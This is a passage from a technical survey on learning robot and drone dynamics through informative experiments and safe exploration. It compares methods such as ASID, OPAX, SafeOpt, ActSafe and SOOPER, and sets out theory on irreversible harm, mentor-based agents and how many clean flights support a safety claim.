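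ASID did worst when the rod's weight was centred, succeeding in one of three attempts. Memmel and colleagues explain that several parameter values then fitted the recorded motion about equally well, which left the corrected simulator too inaccurate. An informative experiment can still leave an ambiguity that matters for the task.

Because the other policy did no exploring, these trials don't show whether maximising Fisher information is better than exploring in some other way. The simulated tests address this by comparing ASID with random exploration. With ASID, the rod's average tilt was less than 1° for each of three weight distributions, compared with 4° to 15° after random exploration. In a ball-striking task, ASID succeeded in only 28% of attempts, while random exploration led to success in 11%.

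### Legged robots

An exploration policy trained from scratch can make a legged robot move erratically. In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) therefore kept a walking policy that already worked and optimised only the commands it received, such as speed and gait. Their robot was a four-legged Unitree Go2 carrying 4.7 kg, about a third of its weight.

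They first estimated its mass distribution and motor behaviour from hand-designed motions. In a second stage, they used the improved simulator to choose commands that minimise $\operatorname{tr}(F^{-1})$, ran them on the robot and refitted the parameters. The table shows the errors of the final task policies on the real robot, relative to a policy trained with the standard parameters plus the known payload.

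| Task | Wider randomisation, no fitting | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward jump | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Turning jump | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Following speed commands | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Following tilt commands | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The second stage helped most with turning and tilting, which the hand-designed motions had probably exercised too little. The final error on an 85 cm forward jump was 3.6 cm. The error was larger when the second stage used random commands, so the improvement did not come only from more data. But the informative commands also made the robot move faster and use more high-torque gaits, including one in which all four feet leave the ground together. Sobanbabu and colleagues ran only the first stage on a humanoid robot, partly because its dynamics are safety-critical.

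Even vigorous motion can leave the effects of different parameters hard to tell apart. If a steady force pushes a mass against damping, a heavier mass with less damping moves almost like a lighter mass with more. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues, 2026) compared a steady push with one that alternated between strong and weak. Each fit reproduced its own trajectory almost down to the noise, but only the alternating push led to correct parameters and accurate predictions of a new trajectory. A close fit to the data used for fitting is therefore weak evidence that the parameters are correct.

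They measure the entanglement with

$$S_i=\frac{1}{(F^{-1})_{ii}},$$

where $(F^{-1})_{ii}$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of $F^{-1}$. This is the information about parameter $i$ that remains after allowing for uncertainty about the others. If two parameters each have an information of 100 but their effects have a correlation of 0.99, only about 2 remains for each. The A criterion already takes this into account, since $\operatorname{tr}(F^{-1})=\sum_i 1/S_i$, but a design can also improve its score by moving the robot harder without separating the effects. Shin and colleagues therefore give extra weight to the ratio $S_i/F_{ii}$. They also divide each run into five segments and score each parameter by the segment that isolates it best.

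On a simulated Go2 with 50 unknown parameters, their method reduced the average error to 7.3% of each parameter's search range, compared with 10.3% for Sobanbabu and colleagues' criterion and 11.2% for ordinary walking commands. But on a simulated drone, the E criterion had a lower error than their method, 1.6% compared with 2.1%.

The gain was smaller on a real Booster K1 humanoid. Fitting the simulator to data collected with Shin and colleagues' method reduced its prediction error on new motions by 14.4% compared with the original simulator. The reduction was 11.9% with data from ordinary commands and 10.0% with data from commands optimised using Sobanbabu and colleagues' criterion. Most of the benefit therefore came from fitting the simulator to any real data. Shin and colleagues also report only limited improvements in the robot's control.

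### Learning a model without known equations

If nobody can write down the equations, engineers can learn the whole function that maps states and actions to next states. To plan experiments, they also need to know how uncertain the learned function is at each point.

A *Gaussian process* starts with an assumption about how similar the results are at two inputs $z$ and $z'$, where each input is a state and an action. A common choice is $k(z,z')=\exp(-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$. The *length scale* $\ell$ determines how far the influence of a measurement extends. After $n$ measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the prediction and its epistemic variance are

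$$\mu_n(z)=k_n(z)^\top(K_n+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma_n^2(z)=k(z,z)-k_n(z)^\top(K_n+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_n(z).$$

Here $y$ lists the measured results, $k_n(z)$ the similarities between $z$ and the measured inputs, and $K_n$ the similarities among the measured inputs. As with the linear model, engineers can calculate the variance before they take a measurement.

Suppose the wind force on a drone has a prior standard deviation of 1, and engineers measure it once at 6 m/s with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. With a length scale of 3 m/s, the uncertainty is 0.10 at 6 m/s, 0.80 at 9 m/s and 0.99 at 12 m/s, which is almost unchanged from the prior. With a length scale of 12 m/s, the uncertainty at 12 m/s is 0.48. The data are the same in both cases, so the lower uncertainty comes entirely from assuming that the force changes more slowly with wind speed.

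An *ensemble* is a set of neural networks that makes no such explicit assumption. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the standard method, which is to train several networks of the same design on the same data, but with different random starting weights and data order, and then average their predictions. The networks usually agree where the data determine the answer, and their disagreement elsewhere serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Aoyama, Moura and colleagues (2025), in *Poke and Strike*, separate it from noise by having each of $M$ networks predict both a mean $m_i$ and a noise variance $v_i$. For a single quantity, the total variance is

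$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}v_i}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(m_i-\bar m)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

### OPAX

A planner can use either kind of model to steer a system towards states where the model is uncertain. One algorithm that does this is OPAX, which Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, designed to work in episodes:

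1. Fit a model that predicts each coordinate $j$ of the next state, with a mean $\mu_{n,j}$ and an epistemic standard deviation $\sigma_{n,j}$.
2. Search for a policy that maximises the expected value of
$$\sum_t\sum_j\log\left(1+\frac{\sigma_{n,j}^2(z_t)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$
Half of this sum is an upper limit on the information the episode can provide.
3. During the search, assume that the system moves as favourably for learning as the model allows:
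$$\hat x_{t+1}=\mu_n(z_t)+\beta_n\,\sigma_n(z_t)\,\eta_t+w_t,\qquad -1\le\eta_t\le1.$$
The planner chooses $\eta_t$ for each coordinate, and $\beta_n$ sets the width of the confidence band.
4. Run the policy on the real system for one episode, add the data to the earlier data and return to step 1.

Suppose the model predicts that a command will make the drone lean by between 20° and 40°. The planner can assume whichever angle in that range leads to more informative states. If the drone leans by a different amount, the engineers still get data from a state where the model was uncertain. Unlike FLEX, which considers only the next step, OPAX plans a whole episode, so it can pass through states the model already predicts well to reach an informative one.

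Sukhija and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian processes with common similarity functions, the uncertainty shrinks to zero at every state and action that the allowed policies can reach within an episode. The proof requires the true dynamics to be as smooth as the similarity function implies. For a drone, the reachable states include crashes, and OPAX has no rule against visiting them. A later method, ActSafe, adds one.

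In simulated tests with up to 58 state dimensions, OPAX matched H-UCRL, an algorithm that learns a model for one task, on the tasks H-UCRL was trained on, and did much better on new tasks. With Gaussian process models, a planner that used only the average prediction reduced uncertainty about as quickly as OPAX, so the optimism in step 3 matters more for the proof than it did in that test.

### Exploring everywhere or only where it matters

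*Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (Zheng, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to soft robots, including a real arm driven by air pressure. Random commands explore these robots poorly because successive commands tend to cancel out, so the arm stays near its resting position. Even five times as much random data did not make up for this on the harder of two simulated reaching tasks.

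On a simulated soft arm, the model's squared prediction error was 4.6 times lower than after random exploration and 14 times lower than after H-UCRL had trained on a single task. But the test targets were spread evenly over everything the arm could reach, which favours a method that explores everywhere. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL (2025)* reports the opposite result for two difficult tasks, a simulated four-legged robot running with camera input and a robot that picks up and places objects. On both tasks, models trained on pure exploration data led to much worse performance than models trained on task-oriented data.

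For a fixed candidate policy, exploring everywhere wastes flights and adds risk. OPAX scores a steep dive that the policy will never perform as highly as an equally uncertain lean beside a wall that it will perform every day. Broader exploration makes more sense if engineers will use the model for many tasks, or if an optimiser has yet to choose the policy and could exploit the model's errors in unvisited regions.

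Even data from the right region may not help with the task. *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control (2026)* distinguishes data that improve predictions at chosen inputs from data that improve task performance. TOPLE uses its matrix $H$ to make the same distinction for linear systems.

Aoyama and colleagues let the task determine how accurately an arm must estimate an object's properties. In simulation, they first train a task policy that receives the object's true properties as inputs. They then give the policy increasingly wrong values for one property at a time and record how quickly the policy's success rate falls. This produces an error limit for each property, and the exploration policy earns a reward only when all its estimates are within the limits. On a real object, the arm explores until the uncertainty of its estimates, measured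 with an ensemble, is low enough, and then performs the task.

With this method, the arm hit pucks into an out-of-reach goal in 90% of attempts, after exploring for less than 1.2 seconds on average. Alternatives that did not retrain in a simulator for each object succeeded at most 40% of the time. Engineers could set similar limits for a drone by checking how far each parameter can change before the predicted crash risk becomes unacceptable. But varying one parameter at a time misses individually harmless errors that are dangerous in combination.

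*Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the parameters that the data can identify best and uses the matrix version of $S_i$ to account for the others. A real robot arm had to handle three cubes to learn their mass, inertia and friction, then pick the one with the most friction and balance the stack. It succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 17% when the method ignored the unselected parameters and 8% when it maximised total information about all the parameters.

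In Shin and colleagues' tests on the simulated Go2, the same method had an average parameter error of 37%, more than three times the error from ordinary walking. This may be partly because the method deliberately neglects some parameters. But the parameters that are easiest to identify are not necessarily the ones that matter to a candidate policy. In Yu and colleagues' own simulations, the selected parameters accounted for only 47% to 66% of the prediction error.

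### When a model is confident and wrong

All methods that seek out uncertainty depend on accurate uncertainty estimates, but neural networks' estimates are often inaccurate far from their training data. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials (2025)* examined models that predict the forces between atoms. As inputs moved further beyond the training data, the estimated uncertainty sometimes levelled off or even fell. One possible reason is that some networks use functions whose output flattens for extreme inputs, so their predictions stop changing.

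*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures (2025)* trained models of turbulent flow on one part of the input range and tested them on the rest. An exact Gaussian process gave the best uncertainty estimates. An ensemble came second but was overconfident at the border of the training data. This is a serious weakness for a cautious test programme, which widens the tested range step by step and so takes each new measurement near that border.

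Adding networks to an ensemble does not help if they all make the same mistake. *Position (2025)*, a critique of methods for estimating uncertainty, shows an ensemble whose members agree on a wrong curve because their training favours overly smooth functions. The ensemble counts its errors as noise and gives a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In OPAX, both mistakes would lower a state's score. With a true epistemic standard deviation of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a coordinate contributes 4.6 to the score. If the model swaps the two values, the coordinate contributes 0.01. Visiting the state then adds almost nothing to the planner's objective, so the team may never collect the data that would expose the error.

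A model can also lack an input for a variable that affects the outcome. Zheng and colleagues trained one model of the simulated soft arm without obstacles and then placed a rigid sphere in the arm's path. The model predicted that the arm would pass through the sphere. A model trained with the sphere present predicted the contact correctly. The first model had no input for the sphere, and it may have had plenty of data from the same arm positions in empty space, so its uncertainty could have been low. A drone model with no wind input has the same problem in windy conditions.

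Engineers can reduce this risk by reserving some flights for states that the candidate policy will visit and where the model's estimated uncertainty is low. Ross and Bagnell's method has a similar safeguard, since half its data come from a distribution that does not depend on the current model. If results from these reserved flights fall outside the predicted ranges too often, the team should widen those ranges before using the model to choose the next experiment.

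## Collecting data without leaving safe limits

OPAX sends a system wherever the model is most uncertain, even if that means into a wall. Methods for *safe exploration* add a rule about which experiments a team may run. Most of them follow the same scheme:

1. Start from a *safe seed*, one or more policies or settings that the engineers already know to be safe.
2. Run an informative experiment inside the *safe set*, which at first contains only the seed.
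3. Use the results to rule out some of the models that were plausible before.
4. Add every policy or setting that would be safe even under the worst model still plausible, and return to step 2.

The team needs a seed, meaning a setting already known to be safe, to run a first experiment safely. They also need an assumption about how quickly safety can change between settings, because otherwise a safe result at one setting would give them no information about the next.

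### Raising the wind speed step by step

Suppose a team flies the drone beside a wall in a wind tunnel. The safety margin is the drone's smallest distance from the wall during a flight. At a wind speed of 6 m/s, the team measures a margin of 1.0 m, with an error of at most 0.1 m. They also know that the margin changes by at most 2 m for each 1 m/s of wind speed. The real margin is at least 0.9 m, so it can't fall to zero before the wind speed rises by 0.9/2 = 0.45 m/s. The team can safely fly in winds of up to 6.45 m/s.

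In general, let $y$ be the margin measured at setting $x$, $E$ the largest possible measurement error and $L$ the *Lipschitz constant*, the fastest rate at which the margin can change. A new setting $x'$ is safe if

$$y-E-L\,|x'-x|\ge 0.$$

Suppose the real margin falls by 1 m per m/s, so the drone would touch the wall at 7 m/s. If each measurement happens to be exact, the flights go like this:

| Flight | Wind speed | Real margin | Certified up to |
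|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 m/s | 1.00 m | 6.45 m/s |
| 2 | 6.45 m/s | 0.55 m | 6.68 m/s |
| 3 | 6.68 m/s | 0.33 m | 6.79 m/s |
| 4 | 6.79 m/s | 0.21 m | 6.84 m/s |

Each flight halves the remaining gap to 6.9 m/s. Expansion stops at that speed because the margin is no larger than the possible error. Averaging 100 readings at each speed would reduce random errors to about 0.01 m and move the stopping point to 6.99 m/s, but the team would need many more flights close to the wall.

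The rule also never crosses an unsafe gap. Suppose vortices from a nearby obstacle shake the drone into the wall at wind speeds between 7 and 8 m/s, but not at 9 m/s. To certify 9 m/s from a flight at 6.9 m/s, the team would need a margin large enough to guarantee safety at every speed within 2.1 m/s. That would include the unsafe speeds, which is impossible if $L$ and $E$ are correct. To test at 9 m/s, the team would need separate evidence that it is safe, which amounts to a second seed. If they can adjust more than one setting, they may instead find a safe way around the gap.

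### SafeOpt on a real drone

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built on this idea with SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best setting, such as a controller gain, without trying an unsafe one. SafeOpt models the margin with a Gaussian process and uses the lower end of its confidence interval in place of $y-E$. Among the certified settings that could turn out to be the best, and those near the edge that could enlarge the safe set, it tests the one with the widest interval. A team that only wants to widen the tested range could consider only the settings that could enlarge the safe set.

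In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter et al. (2015) addressed the case where the aim is to learn a model instead of finding the best setting. They used a Gaussian process to classify regions as safe or unsafe, derived an upper bound on the probability of failure, and tested the method on keeping an inverted pendulum upright.

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) ran SafeOpt on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. They tuned two gains of the controller that moves the drone sideways, choosing from 10,000 combinations, some of which were certain to cause a crash. The search started from a stable but sluggish controller. In each experiment, the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and a combination counted as safe if its performance stayed above a threshold close to the starting controller's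 performance. In 30 experiments, the algorithm never tried an unsafe combination, and it found a controller with a fast, smooth response. An ordinary optimiser based on a Gaussian process would have started with a combination that makes the drone unstable.

This is encouraging, but 30 successes are weak evidence of safety. If the experiments were independent, a failure rate of 9% per experiment would still produce 30 successes in a row about one time in 17. Berkenkamp and colleagues also dropped the Lipschitz constant, which they considered one more parameter to tune. They certified a combination if its predicted performance minus two standard deviations was above the threshold, so safety depended entirely on the Gaussian process's intervals.

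### What a wrong smoothness constant does

Sui and colleagues' proof needs much wider intervals. They extend $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations either side of the prediction, where

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta).$$

Here $t$ is the number of the experiment, $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure and $\gamma_t$ the most information that $t$ measurements could provide. $B$ is an upper limit on the squared *norm* of the unknown function, which measures how large and how wiggly the function is relative to the similarity function in the Gaussian process. For the tenth experiment, with $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma_t$ only 1, the intervals extend more than 300 standard deviations, so few settings would qualify as safe.

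According to Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, all the implementations they knew of replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, typically two to four standard deviations. This invalidates the proof. To find out whether it matters in practice, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function, starting from random safe points. They then repeated the experiment with a newer, much tighter formula that still has a proof:

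| How wide the intervals were | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Newer formula, correct norm | 0 |
| Newer formula, norm set to a quarter of its true value | 1,338 |

The formula was supposed to allow at most about 100 unsafe runs. The exact counts depend on the test function, but the last row shows that a valid proof gives no protection if one of its constants is wrong. A norm that is too high makes the intervals so wide that exploration stops early.

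In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe conclude that nobody can currently derive the right norm from ordinary engineering knowledge, so nobody can ensure that algorithms relying on it are safe in practice. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm during the experiment instead of requiring it in advance. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds a proof that a search using such an estimate is safe.

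Fiedler and colleagues' own solution uses the simpler rule from the wind-tunnel example. Their algorithm, LoSBO, certifies settings using only $L$ and $E$. The Gaussian process only helps choose which certified setting to test next, so an error in it can waste an experiment but can't make one unsafe. $L$ and $E$ both have a physical meaning, and engineers can sometimes derive $L$ from physics or a detailed simulation.

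The team can't safely derive $L$ from the test flights alone. Suppose the drone's margin falls by 0.5 m per m/s up to 7 m/s, where the motors reach full power, and by 5 m per m/s after that. A cautious team might double the slope they have seen and set $L=1$. From 6 m/s they certify flights up to 6.9 m/s, where the margin is still 0.55 m. From there they certify 7.35 m/s, and the drone hits the wall. Every measurement before the crash agreed with their assumption. Data can show that $L$ is too low, if two readings differ by more than it allows, but they can't show that it is high enough for settings the team hasn't tried. A bench test of the motors would have revealed the danger.

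A very large $L$ is safer but slower. In the original example, the team needs seven expansions to get within 0.01 m/s of the stopping point if $L=2$, and 43 if $L=10$. The limit $E$ is also hard to establish, because turbulence has no firm maximum and a single flight in a lull can make the margin look too large.

### From single settings to moving systems

SafeOpt reduces each flight to one or a few numbers and ignores the rest of the data. It also searches a grid of settings, which becomes impractical with more than a few parameters. A method that learns the dynamics can use all the data, but it has to account for where each action leads, because a drone one metre from a wall is not safe if it is flying towards it at 10 m/s.

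SafeMDP (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) collects data safely in systems with a finite number of states. Before visiting a state, it checks that the state is safe and that the system can safely get back. A 2017 method by Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause covers continuous states. It uses a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling while a controller brings the system to rest, to find a region from which the controller always recovers. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that this method requires someone to reset the system by hand at every time step. The method also divides the state space into a grid to compute the safe region, and neither the resets nor the grid is practical for a drone in flight.

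### ActSafe

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, avoid the resets by exploring in whole episodes. Their algorithm, ActSafe, is essentially OPAX with a safety limit. Each step of an episode has a cost between 0 and $C_{\max}$, and a policy $\pi$ is safe if its expected total cost under the real dynamics $f^*$ stays within a budget $d$:

$$J_c(\pi,f^*)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

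For the drone, the cost could be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. With $d=0.01$, a policy is safe if the drone crashes in at most 1% of flights. A policy can include the flight plan and the wind speed in the tunnel.

The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The engineers have at least one safe policy to start from, perhaps from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.
- The cost function is known, and the cost and the dynamics change no faster than known Lipschitz constants allow.
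- The noise is normally distributed, independent from step to step, and equally strong in every state.
- The dynamics have a norm below a known limit. This is the same kind of constant that caused trouble in SafeOpt.

#### Plausible models and the safe set

After each episode, ActSafe refits a Gaussian process to the dynamics. With $\mu_{n,j}$ and $\sigma_{n,j}$ defined as for OPAX, a model $f$ is plausible if every coordinate $j$ stays within the confidence band for every state and action $z$:

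$$|\mu_{n,j}(z)-f_j(z)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(z).$$

ActSafe keeps only the models that have satisfied this condition after every episode so far. Let $P_n(\pi)$ be the highest expected cost of $\pi$ under any of them. Suppose one drone policy has a crash risk of at most 0.6% in every plausible model, while another has a risk of 0.2% in most models but 3% in one. With a budget of 1%, the first has an acceptable worst case and the second does not, even though the second may in fact be safer.

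In the proved version, a new policy $\pi$ enters the safe set if it is close enough to a policy $\pi'$ already in it:

$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d.$$

The distance $D$ is an upper limit on how much higher the cost of $\pi$ could be than the cost of $\pi'$. It includes the immediate cost of acting differently and the later cost of ending up in different states. It is extremely conservative because it grows with the square of the episode length. In the example, the first policy leaves 0.4 percentage points of the budget unused. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm and flights last 100 steps, or two seconds, a new policy satisfies the rule only if it changes each next state by less than about 4 nanometres.

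As and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is hard to evaluate for continuous states and actions, so in practice they use a more direct rule, which accepts a policy if its worst-case cost across the plausible models is within the budget. If the real system is among those models, the policy is safe because its real cost can't exceed the worst case. Unlike the wind-tunnel rule, the direct rule can accept a policy that is quite different from all earlier ones, provided the model is accurate in the states that policy visits.

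#### Two stages and one guarantee

In the first stage, ActSafe repeatedly picks the safe policy that is expected to visit the most uncertain states, assuming, as OPAX does, that the dynamics are favourable for learning. The new data shrink the set of plausible models, which lowers the worst-case costs, so more policies count as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to the second stage and looks for the safe policy with the highest reward.

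A team with a fixed candidate policy doesn't need the second stage. They can stop exploring as soon as the candidate's worst-case cost is within the budget. If expansion stalls before then, they can't tell whether the candidate is dangerous or just unproven.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy ActSafe tries is within the budget. They also prove that, after enough episodes, the final policy is nearly as good as the best one safe expansion could have reached. But the number of episodes the proof requires grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

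The safety guarantee applies to the *expected* cost of each episode, so individual flights can still fail. A budget of 1% allows an average of one crash per 100 flights. The team can choose a smaller budget, but not zero, because normally distributed noise always leaves some chance of a gust strong enough to cause a crash.

#### From the proof to neural networks

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, a pendulum with a speed limit and a cart that has to balance a pole without rolling too far. ActSafe stayed within the limits during all ten episodes of exploration. OPAX broke them, and so did a version of ActSafe that planned with only the average prediction. ActSafe then performed somewhat worse on the pendulum task because it was more cautious. Even the Gaussian-process version of ActSafe differed slightly from the one in the proof, because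 it estimated the worst case from a sample of simulated runs.

The scaled-up version differs much more. It replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks that predict from camera images, and approximates the worst case by adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. As and colleagues tuned the penalty's size by hand. The main tests set the limit at an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, so a "safe" policy could still break the rules occasionally. ActSafe exceeded the limit far less often than the other methods, though one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly higher rewards.

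The scaled-up version also needs a warm-up of 200,000 steps with no safety limit, because a newly initialised network cannot yet usefully predict what is dangerous. This was only 4% of the training data, but for a drone at 50 steps a second it would mean more than an hour of unrestricted flight. As et al. suggest collecting such data under supervision. They also trained in one simulator for 300,000 steps and then continued in another with different motor gearing and floor friction. The transfer was not always safe without the uncertainty penalty and an optimiser designed to stay within limits.

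Safety limits did not always slow learning. On a difficult version of the cart task, ActSafe explored enough in a million steps to find a good policy, while OPAX needed 1.25 million, probably because it also explored unsafe states irrelevant to the task.

#### Checking every sampled model

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticise earlier methods for proving safety using an exact worst case, then replacing that worst case with heuristics that have no such proof. Their algorithm draws a finite number of models from a Gaussian process and requires the policy to be safe, with some margin, in each of them. If one sampled model is close enough to the real system, the policy is also safe on the real system.

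This makes the proof apply to the algorithm only if the team samples enough models. For a state with 12 coordinates and a 1% chance of failure, the formula requires at least 1,800 models if the norm limit is 1, and more than 100 billion if it is 2. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in their experiments, which included tests on real robots, but a team that uses fewer than the formula requires loses the formal guarantee. The seed must also be safe in every model that the engineers consider possible at the start. They can get it from a simulator if they can bound how far the simulator differs from reality.

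*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) describes a method for exploring to reach a goal when the results of actions are partly random. Its tests also included real hardware.

### Filters, backup controllers and pilots

Engineers can also let a system explore freely and intervene when it gets too close to danger. A *safety filter* checks each command before the system carries it out and changes it if necessary. For example, if the exploration policy outputs a 40° lean beside the wall, the filter might reduce it to 25°. Engineers can add a filter to almost any learning method, but As and colleagues warn that it can make exploration arbitrarily poor. If the planner doesn't account for the filter, it may keep selecting the 40° lean because the model's predictions for it remain uncertain, and the drone will keep collecting data at 25°. The planner should therefore include the filter in its predictions,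 and the team should fit the model to the commands the drone actually received.

A *backup controller* takes over completely from the new policy. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, uses a cautious policy from a simulator or earlier data as the backup. Before each action the new policy proposes, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then switching to the backup. If the total is below the budget, the new policy may act. Otherwise the backup takes over.

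Suppose a drone may spend at most 50 steps outside its corridor and has already spent 30. If the next action could lead to 15 more steps outside before the backup brings the drone home, the total could reach 45, so the action can go ahead. If it could lead to 25 more, the backup takes over immediately. SOOPER trains the new policy in simulated flights that end whenever the backup would take over, so the policy learns to avoid triggering the backup when it can do better on its own.

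Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER keeps every episode within its expected budget, and they tested it on real hardware. The proof requires the backup controller to be safe in every plausible model. A controller tuned in calm air may not be safe in gusts, which is when the drone would need it. Some other methods assume an emergency stop that works in any state. Wendl and colleagues call this assumption restrictive, and it fails for a drone, which can't stop instantly in mid-air.

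A human pilot can also act as the backup, but people react slowly. A drone flying at 5 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 2.5 m to stop. An onboard computer that reacts within one control step adds 0.1 m. A pilot who takes a second to react adds 5 m, so they can't prevent a crash if the danger is noticeable only 4 m from the wall.

But a pilot can notice dangers missing from the model, such as a person walking into the test area. SafeOpt, ActSafe and SOOPER enforce only limits that engineers have specified or the system can measure. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) tries to infer missing limits from safe demonstrations alone, and so far has tested the method only in simulation. But demonstrations can be ambiguous. If a year of delivery logs contains no flights within two metres of a wall, such flights may be dangerous,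 or there may have been no parcels to deliver there.

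## Working out how much dangerous data can be collected

Methods for safe exploration keep the risk of each flight low, but the risk adds up over a campaign. If each flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a crash, a team has a 5% chance of at least one crash in 51 flights and a 63% chance in 1,000. The number of these flights a team can risk depends first on whether it can recover from a crash.

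### Ergodicity and irreversible harm

An environment is *ergodic* if a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. A learner can then try everything and recover from any losses later. Much of the theory of learning relies on this or a similar assumption. A crashed drone can't fly again, but a team with spares can carry on almost as if it could, whereas an injury to a passer-by can't be made up for in this way.

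*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, without ergodicity, an asymptotically optimal agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, it eventually does as well as anyone could from the position it has reached. This is a weak requirement, because an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap also meets it. An agent is "incapacitated" if, after some point, it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself with even a small fixed probability, like a drone locked in a hangar for good.

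The theorem makes one assumption about the real environment, which is that rewards never settle near their maximum forever. The proof starts by supposing that the agent flies at full speed towards a wall ten times and then never again. Now imagine an environment that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, but in which an eleventh attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. Nothing the agent has observed rules this out. If the agent never makes the eleventh attempt, it does much worse than it could in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any number of attempts and any behaviour, so the agent has to keep trying everything for as long as it has the opportunity. If each attempt destroys it with probability at least $\varepsilon$, then

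$$\Pr(\text{survive } n \text{ attempts})\le(1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

which falls to zero as $n$ grows.

### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. At each step it either does what it currently believes is best or hands control to a mentor, such as a human pilot. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to hand over. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over eventually falls to zero, and Mentee's performance at least matches the mentor's in the long run. Mentee still isn't safe overall, because it can destroy itself by doing something it wrongly believes is good.

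Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. This was an easy test of the idea, because a human pilot doesn't know where all the traps are.

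*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, a learner with access to a mentor either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The learner can avoid both if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extended this to agents that must also perform well. It assumes *local generalisation*, meaning that the mentor's advice for one state is nearly as good in similar states. The agent asks for help when it is considering an action that the mentor has not yet recommended in any sufficiently similar state. As the number of steps grows, the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

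The second of these takes a very long time. Ignoring constants, the share is $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ for a state with $n$ coordinates. After a million steps, it is 3% for one coordinate and 59% for 12. With 12 coordinates, reaching 10% would take $10^{26}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are. They suggest that existing data could greatly reduce the number of requests, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

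### What the theorem means for a limited campaign

Unlike Cohen and colleagues' setting, a test campaign ends, and the engineers don't have to take every computable environment seriously. They know that hitting a wall brings no lasting reward, so they have no reason to keep checking.

Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent which weighs possibilities by a prior may rationally stop exploring. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another either gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or never gives any reward. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is about 1%, and further attempts aren't worth the lost reward. The agent may miss a higher reward this way. A test team accepts the same kind of loss when it leaves some states untested and keeps the drone out of them.

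The theorem therefore doesn't show that a test campaign must end in disaster. But its last step applies to any programme that continues indefinitely with a fixed risk per flight. A company that tests new versions year after year has to reduce the risk over time, for example by using at most half of its remaining risk allowance each year.

### How many clean flights support a claim

Suppose each flight crashes with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ flights without a crash is $(1-p)^n$. If we set this equal to 5% and solve for $n$, we get

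$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p},$$

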